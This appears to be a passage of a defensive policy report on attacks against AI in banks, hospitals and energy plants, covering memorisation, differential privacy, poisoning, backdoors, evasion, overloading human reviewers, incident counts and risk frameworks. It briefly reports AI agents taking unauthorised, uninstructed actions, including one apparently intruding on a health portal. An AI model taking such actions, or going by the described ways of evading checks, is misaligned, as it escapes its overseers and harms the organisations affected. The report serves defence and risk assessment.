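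Developers can remove duplicates and personal details before training. To test for memorisation, they can plant a random six-digit number in the training text and later check how the model ranks it among the million possibilities. If it ranks first, the model has almost certainly memorised it. A supplier's model can memorise a hospital's letters only if somebody trains it on them, so the hospital should check whether its contract lets the supplier train on its data. The hospital also needs to take care if it fine-tunes a model on patients' records itself.

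### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single record. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

P(the model is in S, trained on D) ≤ exp(ε) × P(the model is in S, trained on D′)

Under differential privacy with parameter ε, the true-positive rate of any membership attack is at most exp(ε) times its false-positive rate. If ε is 1 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members. If ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Many practical methods also allow a small extra term, δ, which weakens the guarantee slightly. A bank that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε and δ has therefore promised very little.

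To provide differential privacy, developers usually cap each record's influence on every training step and add random noise. This slows training and makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases. If a new kind of fraud appears in only ten records, noise that hides any one of them will also obscure much of the pattern. The developer must also decide what counts as one record. If the guarantee limits privacy loss to ε for each payment, the limit for a customer with 400 payments is 400ε, which is much weaker protection. To protect customers better, the bank would need to cap each customer's total influence.

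Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This method is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover the weights.

### Making a service slow, expensive or unavailable

A small fraud model does about the same amount of work for every payment, so an attacker who wants to slow it down has to send a great many payments. A language model's work depends on the input. In the standard design, the model compares each token with those before it, so a document ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. Long answers add more work, and an agent can add still more by calling tools repeatedly.

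Suppose an ordinary complaint costs the bank's assistant 2p to process and a 300-page attachment costs £2. A criminal who sends 10,000 such attachments costs the bank £20,000. The bank can limit document length, the number of steps an agent takes and total spending. But once the assistant reaches a spending limit, it stops working for honest customers too, so the attacker can still cause an outage.

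Suppliers also limit how much text a customer can process each minute. If the bank's public chatbot and its complaints assistant share a quota of a million tokens a minute, 20 accounts each sending the chatbot 50,000 tokens a minute would use up the quota and stop both. Separate quotas would keep the complaints assistant running, though the bank may have to pay for capacity it rarely uses.

Attackers can also overload the people who check a model's decisions. The bank sends payments that score between 0.7 and 0.95 to analysts. If ten analysts each check 12 payments an hour, they can handle 120 an hour, which is enough for the usual 100. If attackers add 60 odd-looking payments an hour, the backlog reaches 320 after eight hours, and a new payment then waits two hours and 40 minutes. The attackers can make real purchases on their own cards, and they could use a copy of the model to find out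 which ones will score in the right range.

To keep up, the analysts would have to cut their time on each case from five minutes to less than four, or the bank would have to raise the threshold for review. Either change would help the group get stolen-card payments through at the same time. The bank can review the payments with the largest potential losses first and limit how many places in the queue linked accounts can take. It should also decide in advance what to do when the queue is full, because refusing every waiting payment harms honest customers and approving them all lets the stolen-card payments through.

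## How often do such attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Most success rates in attack research come from experiments, where researchers choose the target and count every attempt. Nobody keeps an equivalent count for the banks, hospitals and energy companies that use AI. Public records mix real crimes with researchers' demonstrations and reports of flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, and surveys mostly measure what firms worry about.

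### Recorded cases

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, along with case studies. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro counted only 31 case studies accepted since 2020. By April 2026 there were 42, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

These totals include more than crimes. *Case Studies Page* reproduces an early list that includes the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, but also a misconfiguration at the facial recognition company Clearview AI and MITRE's own physical attack on a face identification system. The increase from 31 to 42 doesn't show that attacks became more common, because the catalogue may grow as more firms take part. MITRE CTID, the MITRE centre that helps to expand ATLAS, reports that it has made cases easier to submit, and its contributors include Citigroup,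 JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. Cunningham (2026) describes a recently added filter for the maturity of each technique, which should help a bank separate established methods from speculative ones.

In one ATLAS case, MITRE reports that criminals attacked a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, leading to losses of more than $77 million. *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* explains that they used a virtual camera app, which feeds prepared footage to software that expects a live picture. They presented a generated video, and the system accepted it as the victim. They could then act in the tax system under the victim's name, and they sent invoices to supposed clients as part of a wider fraud.

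This was an attack on an AI system because it gave a trained model a false input. But the criminals replaced the whole picture instead of calculating small changes to it, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers prefer simple methods. The scheme also needed false invoices, so the $77 million probably overstates the loss caused by the model's mistake alone. A bank that checks new customers' faces through their phones could be attacked in the same way.

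Other well-documented cases had no known victims. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a reported vulnerability, and Cartella and colleagues attacked a working fraud detection system as a demonstration. Trend Micro's contribution to ATLAS documents a route to AI infrastructure through cloud services and containers, the packages in which many firms run their software. It came from the company's research, so it is evidence of what an attacker could do, not of how many have tried.

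Alber and colleagues studied poisoned medical language models in a simulation. A hospital can use that experiment to decide what to test, but cannot estimate from its success rate how many attacks happen each year, because the experiment began with the false data already in place. A criminal would first have to want to poison the model and then find a way to do it.

### Incidents in which nobody attacked the AI

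Several prominent incidents in 2026 involved AI but were not attacks on it. The main example in finance is the hacking of South Korean banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches came to light on 30 September and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Investigators reportedly found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that searches systems for weaknesses and works out how to attack them. ARTEX can connect to models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (The Korea Times, 2026).

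The reported targets were ordinary computer systems. The breach at Shinhan Bank affected about 25,000 customers, and the attackers appear to have entered through a third-party system used by loan brokers, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. Mint also reports that the authorities had not confirmed that AI carried out the attacks. The attackers' identity was also unknown, and a Chinese-language tool is poor evidence of who used it, because anyone can download such software.

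If criminals used AI to carry out these attacks, the incidents are evidence that they can attack banks faster and with less skill, but not of how often they poison fraud models or plant instructions for banking assistants. A bank that counted the incidents as attacks on AI might spend money protecting its models when a broker's login page was the more urgent problem. The publicity an incident receives is also a poor measure of its size. The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* compares the Shinhan breach with an earlier one at Lotte Card, which exposed the information of nearly 3 million customers.

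In other incidents, agents caused harm without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* cites a hacking incident involving Australia's national health portal as an example of AI agents carrying out unintentional cyberattacks, and mentions the Australian government's complaint that OpenAI took 84 days to report it. The unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests also involved no outside attacker. Such events may be control incidents under the US agencies' October definition, which covers only uninstructed actions.

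The health portal's operator has suffered an intrusion whether a criminal or a badly controlled agent caused it. But in this case the AI system was the intruder, not the target. If an incident database files attacks by AI systems and attacks on them together under "AI security", its counts will be misleading about how often hospitals' own AI systems are attacked.

### What practitioners have reported

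Interviews and questionnaires can uncover attacks that were never made public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most were not equipped to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks or respond to them. The 28 organisations were most concerned about poisoning. An organisation that cannot detect attacks cannot say how often they happen, so these interviews are better evidence of how prepared organisations are than of how often attacks occur.

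For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse and colleagues anonymously surveyed practitioners about attacks as well as concerns. They found that poisoning and evasion (the use of adversarial inputs) occurred in practice, but concluded that they were less common than ordinary security incidents. They described their work as the first published estimate of real machine-learning security incidents that the media had not covered. Anonymity probably made respondents more willing to report attacks, because firms have little to gain from disclosing them.

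Even so, practitioners could report only the attacks they had recognised. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier study of 83 practitioners that found low awareness of machine-learning security, and another that found evidence of rudimentary attacks in 15 interviews. Low awareness can lead some people to miss real attacks and others to call any strange input an attack. The questionnaire also predates the spread of assistants that search a company's documents and act through tools, so it is a poor guide to how common prompt injection is now.

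The US Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 in-depth interviews from late 2023. According to Carlson (2024), the participants came from financial institutions, technology suppliers, industry associations, and companies that fight fraud and money laundering. The financial institutions ranged from local banks and credit unions to global firms. Duo's *The unique AI cybersecurity challenges in the financial sector* highlights two of the report's themes: the difficulty of seeing how "black-box" AI systems work and the need for better maps of where their data comes from.

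Both problems make attacks harder to trace, but the Treasury's 42 interviews can't be used to calculate an attack rate. The Treasury collected experts' accounts of uses, threats and good practice, and did not count incidents in a random sample of banks. Some participants were technology suppliers rather than banks. The report also covers fraud committed with AI, such as voice faking, so it mixes those concerns with concerns about attacks on banks' AI models, such as poisoning.

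### The 2026 survey of UK financial firms

The latest official survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. The Bank carried it out with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. The survey was voluntary and stayed open until 31 July, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire.

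Of the firms surveyed, 86% use AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported 75%, and the figure for 2022 was 58%. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the last two surveys, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Part of the rise could therefore come from a different mix of firms.

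DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents saw a high or severe risk that attackers would exploit AI-related cyber threats on a large scale now, and 80% saw one over the next one to three years. If these percentages refer to the 105 firms that answered in full, they represent about 60 and 84 firms. They measure opinion, and a firm can reasonably rate a risk as severe without having been attacked.

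"AI-related cyber threats" is also too broad a category to show how often anyone attacks AI. A security manager worried about tools like ARTEX and one worried about poisoned training data could both choose "high". Other answers suggest that attacks made with AI were a large part of the concern. In a separate question, 80% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to have a moderate or high impact on their risk within two years. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that managers were concentrating on finding and patching vulnerabilities, the usual response to faster hacking. A patch would not stop the forty accounts from training the invented bank's model to treat their payments as safe.

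The survey is more useful for judging whether firms would notice an attack. Although 94% had firm-wide policies or principles on AI, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for data leakage or periodic reviews. Firms also knew much less about the systems they bought than about those they built. Lewis Silkin puts the share relying on deep technical understanding at 77% for in-house systems and 24% for third-party ones. For third-party systems that firms considered highly material, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. If someone tampers with one of those models, the firm may find out only if the supplier notices and tells it.

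Surveys by suppliers need still more care, because suppliers benefit when customers plan to spend more. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* describes a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 senior executives at large financial firms by Finastra, which sells software to banks. 40% named the deployment of AI as one of their biggest security challenges, and security spending was expected to rise by an average of 40%, partly because of AI-related threats. Neither figure measures how often attacks happen.

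Finastra also found that 99% of UK firms use AI, whereas the Bank and the FCA found 86%. Both figures can be right, because Finastra questioned executives at large firms and the official survey included a wider range. But surveys that differ this much on how many firms use AI could differ far more on how many have had an "AI incident". One firm might count an employee pasting a customer's details into a public chatbot, while another might count only deliberate attacks on its own models.

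### Why attacks go uncounted

A bank usually records a successful evasion of its fraud model simply as fraud. When the thief in the earlier example buys £450 of gift cards, the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank refunds it. The record shows a stolen card and a payment that the model failed to stop, but not that the thief had tried other amounts on other cards to find the limit.

The bank's totals would not reveal much either. Suppose the bank suffers 5,000 fraudulent payments a month and the model normally misses 500 of them. Chance would make that number vary by about 20 in a typical month. If thieves who had studied the model got another 20 payments through, the total of 520 would look normal. Slow poisoning is also easy to mistake for drift, and someone who copies a model with ordinary queries may leave no trace except a busy customer account.

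Automation can make this worse, because fewer people look at individual decisions. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports a warning from a 2026 global survey that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. Even when someone notices an error, the firm has to investigate before calling it an attack. It may reasonably stop once it has refunded the customer and corrected the decision, since finding the cause could cost more than the loss.

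Firms also lack agreed categories for recording AI failures. At a February 2026 meeting of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of public and private experts, participants in one workshop were asked whether they agreed on what failure looks like in advanced uses of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that they discussed speed, autonomy and shared dependencies as sources of failure. These can cause one weakness to affect several firms, and each firm might log it differently, for example as a supplier outage or a model error.

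A public count includes only attacks that get through several stages. The victim has to notice the harm, trace it to the AI system and let somebody publish it. With invented numbers, two very different years can produce the same count:

| | Many hidden attacks | A few obvious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 2,000 | 5 |
| Victim notices the harm | 400 (20%) | 5 (100%) |
| Victim traces it to the AI system | 20 (5% of those) | 4 (80%) |
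| Case becomes public | 2 (10% of those) | 2 (50%) |

Nobody knows what percentage of attacks are published, so we can't estimate the number of attacks from two published cases. The number of published cases could also double without any increase in attacks if investigators became twice as good at tracing harm to AI systems.

New reporting rules may help record the most serious cases. According to Legal 500, the FCA said in October 2026 that firms will have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under the rules that already cover major incidents. An agent that nearly sent a large payment to a criminal might then appear in the regulator's records, but a £450 fraud almost certainly would not, even if the same weakness allowed thousands of such frauds. The reports will also need to distinguish attacks from malfunctions, because "AI failure" could mean either.

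### What a lack of reports can show

If an attack would be hard to hide, a lack of public reports is evidence that it rarely happens. If criminals had used planted instructions to empty thousands of bank accounts, customers would have complained and journalists would probably have found out, even if the banks didn't understand the cause at first. The small number of public cases is therefore reasonable evidence that large, obvious attacks of this kind are not frequent. It is much weaker evidence that small frauds that pass as ordinary losses are rare, or that membership inference is, since its victims may never know that anyone learned anything.

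A small number of past attacks is also less reassuring if attackers have had few opportunities. Although 80% of the UK firms that answered the full survey had deployed AI agents, most of these agents supported human decisions, and only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. Criminals can't redirect payments through agents that have no power to make them, so the lack of such thefts so far is poor evidence of what will happen when more agents have that power.

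Fraud models are different because criminals already have a strong motive to evade them. A bank can improve on the public record by examining its own losses. It could take a random sample of 200 frauds that its model missed and look for signs of probing, such as a run of refused payments at the same shop followed by one just below the limit. If 10 of the 200 showed such a pattern, the estimate would be 5%, though with a sample that small the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. The count would include some honest customers' failed payments by mistake, and it would miss thieves who had practised on a substitute model.

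## Why do the consequences differ between finance, health care and energy?

The harm from an attack depends on what the model decides, how fast its output takes effect, who can notice an error, whether anyone can reverse the damage, and what the organisation can use in place of the model. Suppose an attack makes a model miss one in ten of the cases it should flag. At a bank, some stolen cards keep working. In a hospital, some patients with bleeding in the brain wait too long for treatment. At a power station, a generator breaks down because nobody knew it needed repair.

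### Finance: from a wrong score to a loss

A fraud model approves or declines a card payment while the customer is still at the till. If it approves a payment on a stolen card, the cardholder will usually notice it on a statement and the bank can refund it, so the bank or the shop bears the loss. Bank transfers are harder to reverse, because a criminal can move the money through several accounts before the victim complains.

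Errors in lending can lead to unlawful discrimination. Suppose a dishonest employee relabels repaid loans from a few districts as defaults, and most people in those districts belong to one ethnic minority. After retraining, the model approves 42% of applications from those districts instead of 60%, while the rate elsewhere stays at 60%. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, so only a comparison between groups would reveal the problem. In many countries the bank could be breaking discrimination law even though its managers never intended to discriminate. The bank can reconsider the applications, but by then some applicants will have lost the house they wanted to buy.

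Banks also use models to look for money laundering. A victim of card fraud may complain when a model misses the theft, but a customer who is laundering money has no reason to report the model's mistake. The bank may learn of it only when the police or a regulator traces the money, perhaps years later. It may then face a penalty for failing to detect and report the payments, and it is unlikely to recover the money.

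A trading model's error can spread to other firms. If a false news story causes one firm's model to sell £10 million of a company's shares, the sale might push the price down by 1%. Other firms' models may respond to the fall by selling too. The price may recover once the company denies the story, but anyone who sold in the meantime still bears the loss, because the buyers did nothing wrong and are entitled to keep their shares.

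The fallbacks also differ. The bank can temporarily replace its fraud model with fixed rules, such as refusing foreign payments above £500, and ask its analysts to check more cases. This would let through more fraud and annoy more honest customers. A trading firm can often stop trading, but hospitals and power grids have no equally safe option.

### Health care: how much the doctor relies on the model

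A model that detects bleeding in brain scans can sort a hospital's queue so that a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) sees the most suspicious scans first. If the model misses a bleed, the radiologist will still read the scan, but perhaps hours later. If the hospital uses the model as a second opinion, the radiologist can overrule it at once, but may be reluctant to if it is nearly always right.

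Suppose the hospital scans 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a bleed. The model normally finds 19 of them and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. It marks 981 scans as clear and is right about 980 of them, or 99.9%. An attack then makes it miss five more bleeds, so it marks 986 scans as clear and is still right about 980, or 99.4%. A radiologist who has learned to trust a "clear" result would hardly notice the change, even though the model now misses six patients instead of one. A second doctor who rechecked 100 of the "clear" scans at random would have about a 53% chance of finding none of the six.

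The hospital could ask radiologists to record their own reading before they see the model's. This protects their judgement but takes longer, and the hospital probably bought the model to save time. If the model fails completely, doctors can go back to reading every scan in order of arrival, provided the hospital still employs enough of them. A refund cannot undo the harm of a late diagnosis, since a few hours' delay in treating a bleed can cause permanent brain damage.

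In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many models that read scans. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the guidance covers user interfaces, risks and data systems throughout a product's life. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says it recommends how to design, develop, deploy and maintain devices, and what manufacturers should submit before selling them.

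This approach suits AI-specific threats better than a single check before sale would, because an attacker could poison the training images during development, change the stored model after a hospital has installed it, or corrupt the data for a later update. But in early 2026 the final guidance was still on the FDA's "B-list" of guidance to publish if resources allow, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May. FDA guidance generally contains recommendations rather than binding rules, so even a final version would leave manufacturers some choice about how to meet the agency's expectations.

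The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans in advance, such as retraining a device's model on new scans. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Hospitals get better models sooner, but an attacker who can reach the retraining data may be able to alter a device that the FDA already authorised. The manufacturer therefore has to protect that data and test each new version as carefully as the first.

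### Energy: why safety systems must not depend on the model

Operational technology monitors or controls physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, is voluntary guidance for operators adding AI to these systems. Predictive models typically run close to the equipment, where they detect early signs of a fault or recommend maintenance. Language models are more common in the company's offices, where they may process data copied from the plant.

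Maintenance advice takes effect slowly. In a fictional example from CISA, a model predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, which leaves engineers time to inspect the machine themselves. The only risk CISA mentions in the example is that the operator might replace equipment too early. An attacker would probably prefer that the model miss a real failure, and engineers have less reason to inspect a machine that seems healthy.

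A model that controls equipment directly leaves operators much less time to respond. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advises limiting active control by AI unless a human is involved. But a person cannot approve adjustments made every tenth of a second, so the plant also needs automatic limits that the model cannot override.

Suppose a model controls the flow of steam to a turbine, and a separate device cuts off the steam if the turbine spins more than 10% too fast. The device has its own speed sensor and follows one fixed rule. If the model has a 1% chance of driving the turbine too fast in a given year, and the cut-off fails one time in a thousand, the chance of both is:

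0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Suppose an engineer replaces the fixed rule with the model's own judgement of whether the speed is dangerous. An attacker who makes the model misjudge the speed then defeats both the controller and the cut-off, so the chance of an accident could rise to nearly 1 in 100. Multiplying the two probabilities works only if the failures are independent. The cut-off therefore also needs a separate sensor and network from the model, because an attacker who can falsify one set of readings consistently, as in the substation meter example, could defeat both.

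CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. It says AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. The turbine example supports a stricter rule for safety systems, that even a very accurate model should not be part of the cut-off, because accuracy in normal use is little evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

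CISA also recommends sending data out of the control network to the model, without giving the model lasting access back in. A hijacked model could then give bad advice but could not open a valve. If the model fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which would weaken this fallback. CISA suggests training them to check the model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or what they can see and hear.

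Attackers can also weaken human oversight with false alarms. If a plant's model raises two real alarms and eight false ones a month, one alarm in five is real. An attacker who adds 90 more false alarms reduces that to one in 50, and tired operators may start to dismiss them all. Ignoring a real alarm can cause deaths, which are irreversible, or wreck a generator that can take months to replace, whereas power can often return within hours of an unnecessary shutdown.

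The boundaries between sectors are not exact. The American Hospital Association, in AHA (2025), notes that the guidance can also help hospitals with energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems. A model that runs the ventilation in an operating theatre has more in common with the turbine controller than with the scan reader. The comparison below therefore takes one or two typical uses from each sector:

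| | Finance: card fraud | Health care: brain scans | Energy: plant equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Whether to approve, refuse or review a payment | Which scan a doctor reads first, or what second opinion the doctor gets | How to adjust equipment, or when to repair it |
| How fast the output takes effect | About a second | Minutes to hours, usually through a doctor | Fractions of a second for control, weeks for maintenance |
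| Who can notice an error | The cardholder, often within weeks | The radiologist, or later a doctor whose patient gets worse | Operators, if they have independent sensors |
| Whether the harm is reversible | Usually, by a refund | Often not, if treatment comes too late | An outage usually is, but injuries and wrecked machines are not |
| Fallback | Fixed rules and more analysts | Doctors reading every scan without the model | Conventional automation or manual control |

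### How one attack could reach many firms

A single wrong decision usually does the least harm in card payments, where a refund can correct most of it. But a fraud model makes millions of decisions, and banks often buy technology from the same suppliers. Suppose five banks use one supplier's fraud scores. A thief who finds a way to make fraudulent payments look legitimate at one bank can try it at the other four, and a backdoor in the supplier's model would reach all five with the next update. If the banks train their own models but buy merchant ratings from the same data company, one set of false ratings could corrupt every model. If the models run on the same cloud provider's computers, an attacker who disables those computers stops them all. Even banks with different models are not fully protected, because a method that fools one model often works on another.

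Banks may also underestimate how much technology they share. *Frontier and agentic AI*, by the Dubai Financial Services Authority and its research partners, points out that having different direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services. For example, two banks might buy assistants from different companies without knowing that both companies use the same language model.

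Several international bodies have warned about shared technology in finance, but most of their warnings concern attacks made with AI. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors, distinguishes these attacks most clearly from risks to AI itself in its statement *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025). The statement lists AI-written phishing messages and faster searches for software flaws as ways AI could amplify existing risks, and data poisoning, data leaks and prompt injection as risks to AI itself. The group also warns that compromised libraries, datasets or cloud services could introduce backdoors.

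The G7 Cyber Expert Group thinks a serious incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many financial institutions, depending on how critical the service is and how easily they could replace it. If ten large banks lost the only fraud-scoring service they can use, card payments might slow down across a country, whereas losing a tool that summarises meetings would only inconvenience banks, even if a thousand of them used it. The group's statement sets no rules or supervisory expectations.

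Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), though the views are their own. They worry mainly that attackers will use AI to find a flaw in common software and exploit it at many institutions before anyone can fix it. They mention attacks on AI only briefly, noting that weaknesses in AI systems can give attackers more places to strike. Their discussion of suppliers applies to both kinds of attack, because many firms depend on a few AI and cloud companies, any of which could become a single point of failure.

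Adrian and colleagues also cite four AI-related weaknesses identified by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally: dependence on suppliers, market correlations, cyber risks, and problems with models and their data. Market correlations can cause harm without an attack if many firms' models react to the same news by selling. An attacker could trigger the same reaction by planting a false story.

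The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, has a similar emphasis. Its paper *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) deals mainly with advanced models that can find and exploit software flaws. In all three of its hypothetical scenarios, criminals or states use such models against financial institutions. None involves poisoning a bank's fraud model or planting instructions for its AI assistant. The ESRB does warn that firms share AI, cloud and security suppliers, and that EU registers of technology suppliers might miss companies further down the supply chain.

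The official response had the same focus. ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) reports that the board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June. ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) adds that the few AI providers depend in turn on cloud companies and open-source software. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank told 110 banks to prepare action plans by the end of October. The warning concerns attacks made with AI, so the "severe" rating is poor evidence that attacks on banks' own models have become more likely.

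### Do shared models create systemic risk?

Systemic risk is the risk that failures spread or coincide until the financial system can no longer perform functions such as making payments. There is good evidence that shared technology can cause wide disruption. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, in which a faulty update to widely used security software disabled computers around the world. It reports estimates that the incident cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. Adrian and colleagues cite an outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a technical problem at the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023.

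None of these was an attack on an AI model. The IMF, G7 and ESRB documents cite no case of an attack on a shared model harming many financial firms. The ESRB also acknowledges that most past cyber incidents in finance affected individual institutions without impairing the wider system. The claim about shared models therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and on comparisons with other technology.

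A serious counterargument is that banks that buy the same model still have different customers, train it further on different data, set different thresholds and add their own controls. A payment that scores 0.69 passes at a bank with a threshold of 0.7 but goes to an analyst at a bank with a threshold of 0.6. A third bank that limits gift-card purchases might stop the payment whatever its score.

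How much these differences help can be worked out for 20 imaginary banks. Suppose that each bank's fraud model has a 5% chance each year of suffering an attack that causes serious losses. If the models are separate and fail independently, one bank suffers such losses in an average year, and a year with five or more victims is very unlikely. If all 20 use the same model and an attack on it harms every bank, the average is still one bank a year, but it consists of 19 quiet years and one in which all 20 suffer. The table adds two cases in which each bank's own controls may stop the attack:

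| Assumption | Average number of banks harmed per year | Chance of five or more in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models that fail independently | 1 | 0.3% |
| Shared model, no effective local controls | 1 | 5% |
| Shared model, local controls fail at 30% of banks | 0.3 | 3.8% |
| Shared model, local controls fail at 10% of banks | 0.1 | 0.2% |

Controls that protect 70% of the banks cut the average harm by 70%, but they cut the chance of a very bad year by only about a quarter. Controls that protect 90% reduce that chance to roughly the level for separate models. The counterargument therefore holds only if local differences are strong. The last two rows also assume that controls fail independently at each bank. If all 20 banks bought their controls from the same company, the controls might fail everywhere or nowhere. The chance of five or more victims would then be 1.5% in the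 third row and 0.5% in the fourth, but every such year would harm all 20 banks.

How much it helps for banks to use different thresholds also depends on the type of attack. Different thresholds help most against adversarial inputs, because a payment altered just enough to pass at one bank may fail at another. They help less against a backdoor whose trigger lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.1, since that payment would pass at almost any threshold. Retraining on a bank's own data might weaken the backdoor but, as the poisoning experiments showed, may not remove it. If an attacker shuts the supplier down, thresholds make no difference, and the outcome depends on each bank's fallback.

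The DFSA paper warns that defensive actions such as these fallbacks can protect one institution but amplify disruption when many take them together. If one bank switches off a suspect model and refuses all payments above £200, its customers can use another card. If ten large banks do so on the same afternoon, some customers will have no card that works and shops will lose sales, even if the attackers have stolen very little. The banks may also turn to the same replacement supplier and overload it.

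Adrian and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate failures at several institutions and their common suppliers. To adapt these exercises to attacks on AI, the organisers could tell several banks at the same time that their shared fraud model is unreliable, without saying whether the cause is poisoning or a fault. They could then measure how many payments each bank refuses and how long its analysts can keep up, and count how many of the banks' recovery plans name the same backup supplier.

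## What do existing risk frameworks require, and what do they miss?

A risk framework sets out how an organisation should identify, assess and reduce its risks. The invented bank could consult about ten frameworks, laws and standards relevant to attacks on its AI systems. Some are laws, which banks must obey. Others are supervisory guidance, in which regulators explain how they interpret their rules, so a bank that departs from it should expect questions. The rest are voluntary, and several are still drafts.

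The frameworks also differ in origin. Some extend a cybersecurity framework to cover AI, some extend a framework for managing AI to cover security, and some set requirements specifically for securing AI systems.

### Adding AI to a cybersecurity framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind. Its six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) break down into 106 outcomes that an organisation should aim for. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add advice about AI to the outcomes where they think it's needed. They divide the advice into "Secure" (protecting an organisation's own AI systems), "Defend" (using AI in cybersecurity) and "Thwart" (protecting against attacks made with AI). This separation is useful because many surveys and official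 warnings mix attacks on AI with attacks made with AI.

Each outcome has a proposed priority in each area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational", which means generally important but less urgent. Four outcomes from the "govern" function show how much the ratings can differ:

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what stakeholders need and expect | 3 | 2 | 2 |
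| Understand which services the organisation depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Set and maintain a tolerance for risk | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Include cybersecurity in company-wide risk management | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Megas and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective, and they expect organisations to adjust them.

Suppose the bank considers data poisoning under the outcome about services it depends on. Under Secure, it would identify which business results rely on the fraud model and tell the teams concerned. The list would include card approvals, the analysts' queue and the quarterly retraining, so the people who manage customer accounts would learn that undisputed payments become training data. Anyone who uses the model's scores would also need to know how to recognise a mistake and what to do about it.

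Under Defend, the bank would do the same for the AI in its security tools. For example, if it used a second model to look for suspicious training records, people should check its findings, and the bank should decide what confidence level a finding needs before anyone acts on it. Under Thwart, standard cybersecurity practice is enough. The general advice for this outcome adds guardrails and a backup plan, such as the fixed rules the bank could use in place of its fraud model.

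A bank that did all this would be better prepared for the criminals with forty accounts, but it would still have to work out for itself how many records to accept from linked accounts and how to test for a pattern the model has wrongly learned to treat as safe. NIST is writing "control overlays" to provide more of this detail. Each overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue and adapts them to a particular use. The planned overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, and agents working alone or together, so the fraud model and the complaints assistant would fall under different overlays.

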